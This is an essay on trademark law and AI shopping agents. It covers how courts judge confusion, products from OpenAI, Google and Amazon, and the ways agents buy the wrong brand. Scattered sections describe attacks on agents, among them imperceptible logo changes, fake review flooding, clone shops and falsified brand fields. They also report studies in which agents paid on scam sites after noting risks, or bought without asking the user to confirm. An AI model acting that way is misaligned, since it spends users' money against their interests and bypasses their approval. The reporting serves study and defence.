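# Trademark Confusion and AI Shopping Agents: Mistakes, Substitutes, Loyalty and Liability

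## What trademark confusion is and what shopping agents do

A trademark is a sign by which buyers recognise the business behind a product, such as a brand name, a logo or sometimes the shape of a bottle. Its owner can stop other traders from using the same or a similar sign in ways likely to mislead buyers about who made or sold the goods. Judges and legislators developed these rules with human shoppers in mind, but AI systems now do some of the searching and choosing. A shopping agent is an AI system that searches for, chooses or buys goods on a user's instruction. It can order the wrong brand, just as a hurried shopper can. It is unclear whether that error matters in trademark law, because the established tests concern confusion among people.

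The agent provider is the company that builds or operates the agent, and the platform is the marketplace or shop where the agent buys. Sometimes they are the same company, as when a customer uses Amazon's assistant on Amazon's site.

### What a trademark owner has to prove

The main federal trademark statute in the United States is the Lanham Act of 1946. Under the Act, a trademark can be "any word, name, symbol, or device", or a combination of these, that a person uses to distinguish their goods from other people's and to indicate their source. That source can be anonymous. A shopper may not know which company makes a favourite soap and still rely on the name to get the same soap again. The usual justification for protecting trademarks is that they save buyers this kind of search effort. Courts have extended the protection to trade dress, the overall look of a product or its packaging.

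Pane (2024), in *Navigating the Algorithmic Marketplace*, summarises infringement as using someone's mark, or a near copy, without permission in a way that is likely to confuse people about where goods or services come from. The owner must therefore show that the mark is valid, that another trader used it without permission, and that confusion is likely, which means probable and not merely possible. The owner does not have to prove that any customer was actually confused or that the other trader intended to confuse anyone.

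Two related claims are false affiliation and dilution. False affiliation concerns the mistaken impression that two businesses are connected or that one endorses the other. Dilution law protects only famous marks, against uses that weaken their distinctiveness or harm their reputation, and does not require confusion.

European and British law is similar, except that a trademark owner does not have to prove likelihood of confusion separately when a trader puts an identical sign on identical goods. This makes ordinary counterfeits, which carry another company's mark without permission, comparatively easy cases. A lookalike has a name or appearance close enough to another brand's that people might mistake one for the other. These cases are harder because they usually depend on how a court judges the likelihood of confusion.

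### How courts judge likelihood of confusion

Each US federal appeals court keeps its own list of factors. The best known come from *Polaroid v. Polarad* (1961) in New York and *AMF v. Sleekcraft* (1979) in California, and the lists overlap heavily. The usual factors are these:

- Similarity of the marks. Courts compare how the marks look, how they sound and what they mean, as buyers meet them in the market.
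- Relatedness of the goods. Delta Air Lines and Delta taps coexist because few people suppose that an airline makes bathroom fittings.
- Strength of the mark. An invented word such as Kodak gets wide protection, and a name that merely describes the product gets little.
- The buyer's care. People choose a boat more slowly than a chocolate bar, and a careful buyer is more likely to notice a difference.
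- Actual confusion. Misdirected complaints, mistaken orders and consumer surveys all count as evidence, although the owner can win without them.
- Intent. A trader who chose a name in order to ride on a rival's reputation probably expected the trick to work, and courts draw that inference.
- Sales channels. Two products on the same shelf, or in the same search results, are easier to mix up than two that never meet.

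Judges weigh the factors together, and the weight of each depends on the facts. Barton Beebe's 2006 study of federal opinions found that a few factors drove most outcomes, above all the similarity of the marks. In disputes over website names, as Pane notes, the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours) concentrated on three factors: the similarity of the marks, the relatedness of the goods and both parties' use of the web to sell. The same court held in *Network Automation* (2011) that these three were not a test for every online dispute, so a change in how people shop does not by itself settle which factors matter.

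Courts apply the factors from the point of view of a hypothetical buyer. US courts ask whether an appreciable number of reasonably prudent purchasers are likely to be confused. European and British courts refer to the average consumer, whom the Court of Justice of the European Union described as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect" in *Lloyd Schuhfabrik Meyer v Klijsen* (1999), a case about shoes sold under the names Lloyd and Loint's. This consumer perceives a mark as a whole, rarely sees the two marks side by side, and so relies on an imperfect memory of the one seen earlier. The consumer's level of attention varies with the type of goods.

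Judges in Europe and Britain make a "global assessment", in which they weigh many of the same factors as American courts. One factor can offset another, so very similar marks may cause confusion even if the goods are only loosely related. Confusion includes believing that two businesses are economically linked, so a buyer who mistakes one company's product for a cheaper line from another also counts as confused.

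Almost every element of this description concerns human perception. Judges can use their own experience of shopping to estimate how imperfectly people remember, how their attention varies and how a word sounds when spoken. Pane argues that such concepts may lose relevance, or need substantial reinterpretation, once software filters the choices or makes the purchase. Pane also observed in 2024 that US courts had not yet faced the problem.

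### Before, at and after the sale

Courts also distinguish confusion by when it occurs. The standard case is confusion at the point of sale, where the buyer pays for one company's product believing it is another's.

Initial interest confusion draws a buyer's attention but clears up before the purchase. The Ninth Circuit explained it in *Brookfield v. West Coast Entertainment* (1999) with the example of a misleading motorway billboard. Drivers looking for one video shop leave at the wrong exit, find its rival there, and rent from the rival because it is convenient. They know whose shop they are in, but the rival has gained their business through a misleading sign. American courts disagree about how far this doctrine reaches, and in *Interflora v Marks & Spencer* (2014) the English Court of Appeal declined to adopt it in disputes over search advertising.

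Post-sale confusion arises after the purchase. The classic American case, *Mastercrafters v. Vacheron* (1955), concerned a cheap clock that copied the look of an expensive one. Its buyers knew what they were getting, but visitors to their homes would take it for the real thing. In *Iconix v Dream Pairs* (2025), a dispute over logos on football boots, the UK Supreme Court accepted that confusion arising only after the sale can amount to infringement, although the trademark owner lost on the facts. Both cases concern onlookers, but the term also fits a buyer who first sees the product when opening the parcel. That is rare in ordinary shopping but could be common when an agent does the buying.

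### Three degrees of delegation

For trademark purposes, it is useful to sort shopping agents by when a person last looks at the product before payment. Some agents recommend products and leave the buying to the user, some propose a specific purchase for the user to confirm, and some buy on their own. This scale is more useful here than other ways lawyers have sorted agents. The law firm Linklaters, for example, distinguishes agents that deal with a shop's site, agents that deal with other agents, and intermediary systems that connect many agents with many platforms.

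#### The agent recommends and the user buys

Recommendation was the most widely available form in late 2026. In autumn 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users buy from participating sellers inside the chat. It soon changed course, and by March 2026 it had introduced a redesigned tool for finding and comparing products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet to Let AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, confirms that OpenAI wound down Instant Checkout.

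Google, by contrast, added a checkout. Its Universal Cart, launched in the US on 15 October 2026, is built into Search and the Gemini app, holds goods from several retailers and takes payment through Google Pay. Constantin (2026), in *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*, reports that it draws on 60 billion product listings and that each retailer remains the seller of record, responsible for order confirmations and support. Southern (2026), in *Google's Universal Cart Is Live*, reports that shoppers can pay inside the cart or go on to the shop's own site. Checkout inside an AI product doesn't show that the shopper has delegated much, because a person who fills a cart with suggested items and pays has still chosen what to buy.

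Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, both advises shoppers and acts for them. The Canadian version compares products and tracks prices, but it also helps fill the cart and buy essentials (MobileSyrup, *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada*, 2026). In the US, the assistant handles more than 100 kinds of task, many of them chores that follow a purchase, such as tracking refunds or changing delivery instructions (Sood, *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more*, 2026). Invited US customers can also build a cart by text message and send photos so the assistant can find similar items (EconoTimes, *Amazon Adds Text Ordering to Alexa for Shopping in U.S. Rollout*, 2026), which could easily include lookalikes.

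*AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports research finding that consumers reject about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggest. A rejection may have nothing to do with brand, but the figure gives some idea of how much human judgement is lost when an agent does more than recommend products.

#### The agent proposes and the user confirms

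OpenAI announced ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, at first for US subscribers to its Pro tier, through personal agents that it calls dots. The user adds a payment card once and asks the agent to buy something. The agent prepares the order. The user then reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, explains that the payment network issues a token only after this approval, and that the token stands in for the card number so that neither the agent nor the shop sees the real details. Each approval also leaves a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents this security check for every purchase as a selling point.

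Google followed on 17 November, when it let the Tasks mode of its Gemini assistant make purchases and opened the mode to free users in the US, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) reports that users can set a spending cap in advance and that Google designed the agent to stop and ask before critical steps such as clicking "Buy". To buy a USB-C charger in Google's own demonstration, Gemini compared models, asked the user about wattage and colour, found a discount code worth $10 and paid. Gemini also needs human approval before it gives out payment or private account information, according to Steele's *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (2026). Google concedes that the agent still makes mistakes, and Rijo's *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (2026) adds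 that it sometimes leaves the final click to the user.

Having the user confirm an order is a weaker safeguard against the wrong brand than it appears. The user sees the order the agent has assembled, but perhaps none of the listings it passed over. They would notice a wrong total but might miss one wrong letter in a product name, particularly if they asked for the product by name and assume the agent found it.

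Comet, a browser with a built-in agent that Perplexity released in 2025, uses a shop's ordinary pages through the user's own account. An agent like this can stop at the cart or complete checkout. Linklaters lists Perplexity, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the developers whose agents search, compare and complete purchases. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet in November 2025.

#### The agent buys alone

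In 2026, purchases without any human check were mostly limited to niche uses. Pane's examples from 2024 are replenishment services and smart appliances that detect when supplies are low, compare the options and place the order. Amazon introduced a narrow version in November 2025, when its Rufus assistant became able to buy an item automatically once the price fell to a figure the customer had set. The customer has already chosen the product, so the software determines only when to buy it.

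For open-ended shopping, the available technology allows agents more autonomy than current products do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard from September 2025, lets agents buy within preset limits, but Gemini, which uses it, still pauses for confirmation. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes OpenAI as expecting that users will in time "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, category or period. However, in a Bain & Company survey cited in *What we lose when AI does our shopping* (Bartholomew, 2026), most respondents said they would not want an agent to complete a purchase autonomously. People have said similar things about many technologies that they later adopted, so the survey is weaker evidence of what consumers will want by 2030.

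Shops also affect what agents can buy. Amazon blocks Meta's personal agent, Muse, from shopping on its site, and United Airlines announced in November 2026 that it would restrict agents' access to its booking systems. An agent that can't access the shop that stocks the requested brand can only report failure or look elsewhere, where it may buy a different product.

### The running example

In a hypothetical purchase involving two invented brands, a user tells a shopping agent to buy Tarnwick water filters, which sell for $30. A few days later, Tarnwich water filters arrive instead, which sell for $18. Tarnwick's maker has registered the Tarnwick name as a trademark for water filters and has no connection with the company behind Tarnwich.

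These facts leave out most of what a lawyer would want to know. The agent may have confused the two names, or told them apart and bought the cheaper filter as a substitute. The Tarnwich company may have picked its name to attract Tarnwick's customers, or arrived at it by chance. The user may have approved a screen with "Tarnwich" in small type, or seen nothing until the parcel came. The agent provider may earn a commission on the sale. Later sections vary details like these but keep the names and prices the same.

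## How a shopping agent mistakes one product for another

An agent told to buy Tarnwick filters reads the instruction, searches a shop, compares the results with the request and picks a listing. An error at any of these steps can lead it to buy filters from a rival brand, Tarnwich, instead. The buyer can't tell from the parcel which step went wrong, but the step affects who is to blame. The rival may be responsible if its label was misleading, but is unlikely to be responsible if the agent misspelled the name.

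### Reading the instruction

Agents sometimes receive brand names that are misspelt, misheard or used loosely. Spelling correction usually helps, but it replaces unlikely words with more likely ones. If many more people search for Tarnwich than for Tarnwick, it could change a correctly typed "Tarnwick" to "Tarnwich".

A well-documented example from before today's agents is Amazon's handling of searches for Lush, a cosmetics company that chose not to sell through the site. Lush sued over this and largely won in the English High Court in 2014. De Amstalden and Schafer's *When Brand Distinctiveness is in the AI of the Beholder* (2022) describes how Amazon's search engine correctly recognised "Lsuh" as a typing error for "Lush", but then showed similar products from other brands without telling the shopper that Amazon stocked nothing by Lush.

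De Amstalden and Schafer also imagine a user who says "Buy some Lush for me" and means any bath bomb. Another brand would satisfy this user, and an agent could infer that from the user's habits or from how people generally write about bath bombs. But if the inference is wrong, the agent makes a mistake that no spelling check would catch. A competitor could even encourage the wrong inference by flooding review sites with machine-written posts that treat its brand and Lush as interchangeable.

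Many instructions are also incomplete. If Tarnwick makes filters in several sizes, a careful assistant would ask which one the user needs. *ShopSimulator* (2026) examined failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and found that the model tended to recommend a purchase hastily, without asking the user enough questions.

### Searching

The agent next writes a search query, which may leave out part of the request or put too much weight on a brand. *SkillRL* (2026), a paper on training agents with lessons from earlier runs, lists missing size and price limits among typical shopping failures. *AgenticShop* (2026) reports that models often wrote queries around a brand even when the user's profile stressed what the product should do. This fits a wider tendency among models to favor familiar brands.

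The shop's own search engine then ranks its listings. Older engines looked for the query's words in the listing. Many newer ones convert the query and each listing into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and rank the listings by the angle between their embeddings and the query's. For a query embedding q and a listing embedding d, the usual score is (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which reaches 1 when q and d point in the same direction. Training places texts with similar meanings close together, so a search for "sneakers" also finds "trainers". This can also confuse brands, because a Tarnwick filter and a Tarnwich filter of the same size have nearly identical descriptions and so nearly identical embeddings. If the shop has no Tarnwick filter, the Tarnwich one may well come first. Advertisements add to the risk, and *SkillRL* lists clicks on loosely matched ads as a failure.

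When a shopping agent searches the open web, its search determines the shop as well as the product. Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer, went into administration in January 2026 and became part of Next. Its official website disappeared while customers were still looking for it, and scammers took advantage, as a spokeswoman for the scam-checking service Ask Silver explained in Futurism's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products*. When Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags, some of the links led to fraudulent copies of the shop, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results*.

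*Poisoned AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, by the British enforcement body National Trading Standards, lists the addresses of five clone websites. One adds a letter to the name of Dunelm, a homeware chain. The other four spell Russell and Bromley correctly, mostly with an added word such as "London" or "online". A spelling check could catch the Dunelm clone but would pass the other four, because those false sellers use the correct brand name.

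### Reading the page and the product data

An agent learns about a product from the page that shoppers see, from structured data behind it, or from both. Some agents work from screenshots, and others read the page's text and code. The structured data often comes from a product feed, a file in which a seller describes each item under fixed headings so that marketplaces and search companies can load it. Several of these fields bear on identity:

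| Field | What it identifies | How it can mislead an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Whatever the seller types | "Filter for Tarnwick jugs" contains the right name on another maker's product |
| Brand | The brand, as the seller enters it | The seller enters "Tarnwick" by mistake or on purpose |
| Global Trade Item Number (GTIN) | One product in one size and version | A seller copies the number from the genuine product |
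| Manufacturer part number | The maker's own code for the product | Two makers can use the same code |
| Seller name | The business offering the item | The seller picks a name close to the brand's |

Product titles are a particular problem for goods such as filters, because makers of compatible parts have an honest reason to mention the original brand. An agent that searches for "Tarnwick" will find it in both products' titles.

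The GTIN is the number printed under a barcode. GS1, an international standards body, allots ranges of numbers to companies, and a company should give each size or colour of a product its own number. The last digit is a check digit. In a 13-digit GTIN, it is chosen so that multiplying the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adding the results gives a multiple of ten. Software can use this to catch any single mistyped digit, but not a number that someone has copied whole.

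A product code is still better evidence than a name. An agent that already has the genuine filter's GTIN, perhaps from an earlier order, can reject Tarnwich without judging how alike the names are. But users rarely supply codes, and an agent that takes the GTIN from the first plausible listing repeats any error in that listing. The code also identifies only the kind of product, not the seller or the individual box, so on marketplaces where several sellers share one product page, an agent can find the right page and still buy a counterfeit.

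Product pictures can also lead to errors. *Logo-VGR* (2025) describes one way to check product images on marketplaces. Software finds the logo in the picture, crops it and searches a database on the order of a million logos, and a model then chooses among three candidate brands. If a new brand such as Tarnwich were missing from the database, all three candidates would be wrong.

General-purpose models rely on what they learned in training instead of a database. *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (2025) reports that models shown a logo without any letters, such as McDonald's golden arches, often answered that the brand's name was visible in the image. When the lettering was ornate, they frequently gave the standard brand name even where the text was unreadable. Such an error can affect the rest of the task. *AgentVista* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested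 models from 2025 on long tasks with photographs and found that many failures began with a misidentified object, which led the model to search for the wrong thing.

### Comparing the names

Software can measure how close two names are in several ways. Edit distance counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one word into the other, and Tarnwick and Tarnwich are one change apart. Soundex, an early twentieth-century code for indexing surnames by sound, ignores vowels after the first letter and gives both names the same code, T652. Neither method measures how likely a buyer is to confuse two names. For example, few shoppers confuse Coke with cake, though the words are also one letter apart.

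Companies seeking to register new marks used automated comparison before shopping agents became common. In *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence, and the Role of the Private Sector*, Katyal and Kesari (2020) compared how the US trademark office's search system and four private engines, Corsearch, Markify, Trademarkia and TrademarkNow, find existing marks similar enough to block a new application. They describe the official system as often incomplete and say that private engines using machine learning had emerged to fill the gap. Markify funded the research, although Katyal and Kesari state that they had complete freedom over it.

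A trademark search engine should err towards showing too many results, because a missed conflict can lose the applicant a brand, while an irrelevant result wastes a few minutes of a lawyer's time. A shopping agent must instead discard every near match at the end of its search. The same similarity score that helps a lawyer find Tarnwich could lead an agent to accept it as a misspelling of Tarnwick. Agents built on language models usually apply no explicit similarity threshold. The model compares the names as part of reading the page, so nobody can look up how close a name must be for the model to accept it.

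### Choosing and ordering

A common error in the last step is ordering the right product in the wrong version. *RPTune* (2026), a paper on helping language models search shop catalogues, reports on 700 queries across seven merchants, with ten attempts at each query. Of the attempts that ended in error, 8.1% returned the right product in the wrong version, rising to 27.2% at one merchant. *SkillRL* describes agents that click "Buy Now" before selecting the size or colour, and others that miss a price change after selecting it. A model can also overlook a version that exists. In *OptAgent* (2025), a model assessing search results missed that a wine tumbler came in green, because the colour appeared only in a dropdown menu.

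Agents also buy products that only loosely match the request. *Sentry* (2026) lists rules for avoiding shopping agents' failures, one of which warns against buying "a nearby product just because it is cheap or generally similar". An agent might break this rule by buying an $18 Tarnwich filter for a user who asked for the $30 Tarnwick. Another rule requires the agent to click on the same product it identified as promising in its reasoning. An agent that broke this rule could name Tarnwick correctly in its notes and then order Tarnwich, even though it never confused the two brands.

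Shopping agents sometimes invent links or product details. *AgenticShop* found that models often produced product links with missing or made-up characters, and frequently still gave a detailed explanation of the product. In *Shopping Companion* (2026), 8 of 69 failed runs involved specifications or prices that the agent had invented or attached to the wrong item. An invented link usually leads nowhere, so it does less damage than an invented detail, which can make a real listing look like a match. For instance, an agent might wrongly report that Tarnwick makes the Tarnwich filter.

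It is hard to say how often these mistakes lead to the wrong brand. *ShoppingBench* (2025) sorted 60 failed runs by GPT-4.1, now an old model, and found that missing or mismatched product attributes were the most common type of error. But neither its five error types nor the six in *Shopping Companion* include a separate category for the wrong brand.

### A logo that only a machine misreads

De Amstalden and Schafer describe a mistake that, unlike most of those so far, even a hurried person would not make. A robot shopper scans supermarket shelves for Hinz baked beans. A competitor has altered the Kunz logo on its own tins of beans in a way too slight for people to notice. Any human shopper would read the tin as Kunz, but the robot's software classifies it as Hinz.

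The scenario relies on a known weakness in image recognition. The software turns a picture's pixels into a score for each possible label and picks the highest-scoring label. Changes too faint for people to see can shift those scores a long way if someone calculates them for that purpose. In a 2014 demonstration, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph that people still saw as a panda, and the software labelled it a gibbon. Researchers call such images adversarial examples.

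Fooling an agent with an altered logo would be harder in a shop than in a laboratory. The camera's angle and the lighting change from one customer to the next, and the competitor has to know or guess which software the buyers use. An agent on a website also has the product's name in text, which would contradict the altered logo. De Amstalden and Schafer offer the case as a thought experiment and did not test it.

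The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), which made visible changes to familiar images, such as adding a fourth stripe to Adidas's three, and asked five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to count the altered parts. All five scored 100% on the original images. On the altered logos, they counted correctly in 17.57% of questions about shoe brands and 0.44% of those about car brands. Across all the kinds of images tested, about three-quarters of the answers gave the count for the familiar version instead of the one shown.

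Those models date from the first half of 2025, and they were tested on counting stripes rather than choosing shoes. The result is still relevant because a lookalike may differ from the original only in such small details. People who notice an extra stripe may still be confused. In 2008 a US jury found that Payless, a discount shoe chain, had infringed Adidas's mark with shoes that had two or four stripes.

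### Who is mistaken, the person or the agent

De Amstalden and Schafer argue that the difference between human and machine perception works in both directions. Some marks that confuse people may not confuse an agent, and some that confuse an agent would not confuse anyone looking at the product. That gives four combinations:

| | Agent mistaken | Agent correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Person mistaken** | A convincing clone of Russell & Bromley's shop takes in both | Tarnwich copies Tarnwick's box; a shopper goes by the box, while the agent compares product codes |
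| **Person correct** | The altered Kunz logo from de Amstalden and Schafer reads as Hinz to the software alone | A filter carries a plainly different name, and both recognise it as another brand |

A seller can type "Tarnwick" into the brand field of a listing whose photograph clearly shows a Tarnwich box. A shopper looking at the photograph would see the difference, but an agent that relies on the feed would not. Typing a false brand name takes no technical skill, so mistakes that only the agent makes are probably more likely to arise this way than through clever image manipulation.

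Conversely, an agent may avoid a mistake that a person makes, depending on the evidence it uses. An agent that compares product codes is not affected by copied packaging, but one that works from screenshots may be misled by it, as a shopper would be. Even when both the person and the agent recognise the other brand, the agent may deliberately buy it as a substitute.

### ScamWorld: agents in fake shops

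*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how agents handle false sellers. It cites a real case from 2026 in which Google's top sponsored result for "rolling tv on wheels" led to a fake shop for the supermarket chain ALDI. The real ALDI sold no such television. An agent shopping for its user would have met the same advertisement and shop.

To test agents on sites like this one, Wu and colleagues gathered 88,009 web addresses that people and organisations had reported as scams. They recovered complete pages for about a tenth of them and chose representative examples to rebuild as 363 working scam sites in 26 languages. The sites ran locally, so no money or personal data reached a scammer. Many archived copies had lost their checkout pages, so the researchers reconstructed the missing steps. They also made sure that a sign of the fraud was visible before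 the final action, and for about half the sites they added that sign themselves, based on how scams of that type work. They built another 53 legitimate sites in the same way to check whether an agent was avoiding scams or merely failing to finish tasks.

Each run began with the agent already on the site and an ordinary request from a user. The agent saw a screenshot, the web address and a list of the page's text and controls. Wu and colleagues counted a run as a deception if the agent took the final action, such as a payment, even if it warned the user afterwards. They tested six models:

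| Model | Deceived, all scam sites | Deceived, sites posing as another brand or merchant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 13% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 25% |

The right-hand column covers 120 sites where the borrowed identity was the main warning sign. The average rate across the six models is about 15%, and five of the six did better on these sites than on scams in general. They did worse on sites offering goods or pets the seller could not supply, where rates ranged from 16% to 49%. A plausible web address under the site's own brand more than doubled the odds of deception. Copying a well-known brand therefore seems to have made a fake shop easier to detect, at least for these agents.

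The agents judged mainly by what was on the page rather than by comparing the brand with the web address. When Wu and colleagues hid the address from three of the models, deception rose by only 2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. This is worrying because the address may be the only part of a good clone that differs from the original.

Many of the failures involved scams that the models could recognize. When Wu and colleagues asked the models directly whether a site was legitimate or a scam, the models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them during a task. In 45% of the deceived runs, the agent mentioned a specific risk and then went ahead, so "confusion" describes those purchases poorly. A one-sentence warning in the user's request cut deception by 24 points in the three models that received it.

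The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have done better on the same sites. Several of the models are the cheaper versions in their model families, and stronger ones may be harder to deceive. Every run started on the site, so the rates apply only to agents that have already reached it.

### Lookalikes in honest shops

Other tests and reports from 2025 and 2026 also focus on fraud. For *Scamlexity*, the security firm Guardio built a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Perplexity's Comet browser and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. Comet sometimes refused and sometimes asked the user to complete the checkout, but in some runs it filled in the saved address and card details and bought the watch without asking for confirmation. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* points out that the shop's logo and web address were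 obviously wrong, so an attentive person might well have noticed.

A shopping agent can also go wrong by correctly finding the product requested when that product is a scam. In a single trial described in *Cozy sweater, cold scam*, by the security company F-Secure, a tester gave ChatGPT's shopping tool a description of a sweater from a scam advertisement and part of the shop's name. The tool identified both the shop and the sweater.

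Larger figures appeared around Black Friday 2026. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports on 6,156 shopping runs by nine models. Only Claude Opus never bought the fake deal. A fake deal need not involve another company's brand, so the 37% is not a rate of brand mistakes. *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (Focal News, 2026) cites a finding by the company Podqi that more than 18% of chatbot answers pointed to fraudulent or invalid websites. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines scams with invalid addresses. The same article reports that Spokeo, a data company, found 65 fake sites imitating 60 brands. This count is evidence of the supply of fake sites but doesn't measure how often agents buy from them.

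No published test seems to have given agents the simpler problem in the Tarnwick example, where an honest shop stocks two genuine products with similar marks. In ACES, a simulated shop that researchers built to study agents, they rarely failed when told to buy a named brand, but picking a brand out from its ordinary rivals is easier than telling it from a near-copy. The fraud tests don't cover this problem either, because they measure whether an agent becomes suspicious. The Tarnwich filter is a real product at a believable price, so an agent could pass every fraud test and still buy the wrong filter by misreading one letter.

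## Whose confusion the law counts

A shopping agent can mistake Tarnwich for Tarnwick even when no person does. Whether Tarnwick's maker can sue over that depends on whose confusion trademark law counts. Several of the main legal texts don't specify, probably because their drafters assumed that people would do the buying.

### The wording of the statutes

Neither of the Lanham Act's two main infringement provisions specifies who must be confused. Section 32, which protects registered marks, applies when a trader uses a copy or imitation of such a mark to sell or advertise goods, and the use "is likely to cause confusion, or to cause mistake, or to deceive". Section 43(a), which also protects unregistered marks, repeats this wording and adds what the confusion must be about, such as a link between two businesses.

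American judges have filled the gap by referring to people. Among the decisions Pane collects, a federal court in *WSM v. Hilton* (1982) looked for confusion "in the minds of the public", and an appeals court in *Select Comfort v. Baxter* (2021) asked about "the relevant average consumers". In Europe, the legislation itself specifies whose confusion counts. EU law requires a likelihood of confusion "on the part of the public", and the UK's Trade Marks Act 1994 uses the same phrase.

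The TRIPS Agreement, a 1994 World Trade Organization treaty, sets minimum standards for intellectual property. Article 16.1 gives trademark owners the right to stop others from using similar signs on similar goods where that use would result in a likelihood of confusion, but it doesn't specify whose confusion. Article 15 defines a trademark as a sign that can distinguish one business's goods from another's, and de Amstalden and Schafer point out that this definition doesn't specify "discernible for whom". Because the treaty sets only minimum standards, a country could probably count agents' mistakes as confusion without breaching it.

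| Text | Who must be confused |
|---|---|
| Lanham Act, section 32, 1946 wording | "Purchasers", at least where the owner alleged deception |
| Lanham Act, section 32, wording since 1962 | Not specified |
| Lanham Act, section 43(a)(1)(A) | Not specified |
| EU and UK trademark law | "The public" |
| TRIPS, Article 16.1 | Not specified |

### What Congress deleted in 1962

When the U.S. Congress passed the Lanham Act in 1946, section 2(d) barred registration of marks likely "to deceive purchasers", and section 32 covered uses likely to "deceive purchasers as to the source of origin of such goods or services". Section 17 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 87-772* (1962) replaced section 32's wording with the present text, deleting both "purchasers" and the reference to the source of the goods.

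Congress intended the deletion as a minor clarification, though on its own it seems to let courts count software's confusion without deciding whether software can be a "purchaser". The House Judiciary Committee's *Registration and Protection of Trademarks* (1961) explains that the word was removed from section 2(d) because the provision covered potential purchasers as well as actual ones, and the committee wanted to prevent misreadings. The committee described the change to section 32 as parallel, and the bill as largely "a housekeeping measure". A U.S. Senate report on an earlier version of the bill treated none of its amendments as substantive.

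Courts have since disagreed about how much the deletion changed. In *Syntex v. Norwich* (1971), a dispute over the drug names Vagitrol and Vagestrol, the federal appeals court in New York concluded that Congress meant to outlaw confusion "of any kind, not merely of purchasers nor simply as to source of origin". But in *Electronic Design & Sales v. Electronic Data Systems* (1992), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the trademark office, relied on the committee's explanation and held that, for goods and services that are sold, the confusion that matters is generally still that of actual or potential purchasers.

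Although the cautious reading fits the legislative history better and the broad one fits the statute's wording better, neither settles whether software counts, because both courts were deciding which people's confusion mattered. A trademark owner relying on an agent's error would have the best argument under the words "to cause mistake", since in ordinary English a scanner can mistake an 8 for a B, whereas "confusion" and "deceive" suggest a mind with beliefs. The text allows this argument, but courts usually treat the three terms as a single test about people's beliefs, and nothing in the history of the 1962 Act would give them reason to do otherwise.

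Lawyers have proposed four quite different answers.

### No human, no case

IPWatchdog's *AI Chatbots and Trademark Confusion*, an opinion article from August 2026, argues that trademark protection fails when the shopper is Claude or ChatGPT. In its strongest form, the argument is that confusion is a false belief about who made or stands behind something, and an agent forms no such belief. Courts infer confusion from what they know of human memory and attention, and companies prove it by surveying people, but an agent converts the information on a page into a choice. If the user asked only for the best noise-cancelling headphones under $300, the user had no belief about the brand either. The brand owner may have lost a sale, but nobody was confused, and a lost sale is not in itself infringement.

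Before today's agents existed, Curtis and Platts (2017) reasoned in *AI is coming and it will change trade mark law* that a program with perfect recollection would not be confused about a product's brand name. The average consumer's imperfect memory would then no longer matter.

The factual part of this argument is wrong. IPWatchdog asserts that an agent "does not mistake one running shoe for another", but every model in the ScamWorld tests fell for some of the sites posing as another brand or merchant. In many of the runs where the agent was deceived, it mentioned no specific risk. Perfect recollection also doesn't help an agent that remembers "Tarnwick" exactly and decides that "Tarnwich" is a misspelling of it.

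A defender of the legal half could accept that agents make errors and still deny that a software error is confusion. But a person is still involved in the purchase even when an agent chooses the product. In the running example, a person typed "Tarnwick". The same person may read a message that the Tarnwick filters are on their way, open the parcel, drink the water and complain to Tarnwick if it tastes bad. Any of these steps can involve a false belief about who made the filter.

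The argument is much stronger when the user named no brand and the agent chose on price and reviews, but then it is hard to see what trademark protection the owner has lost. IPWatchdog complains that a brand's investment goes to waste when a rival's reviews "run hotter". That may well be true, but trademark law has never given companies a remedy for losing customers to rivals with better reviews.

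### The user is still the consumer

The law firm Bird & Bird applies the existing test to the user. Its *Agentic AI*, first published in July 2026, discusses a user who names a brand in a prompt and receives a similarly branded product instead. In that case, the average consumer is "likely the person supplying the prompt rather than the shopping agent itself".

In Europe, this view fits the statute, since software is not a member of the public. It also fits the reason for protecting the mark. A user who asks for Tarnwick filters is relying on what they know of Tarnwick from earlier purchases, advertisements or friends, even when an agent does the shopping.

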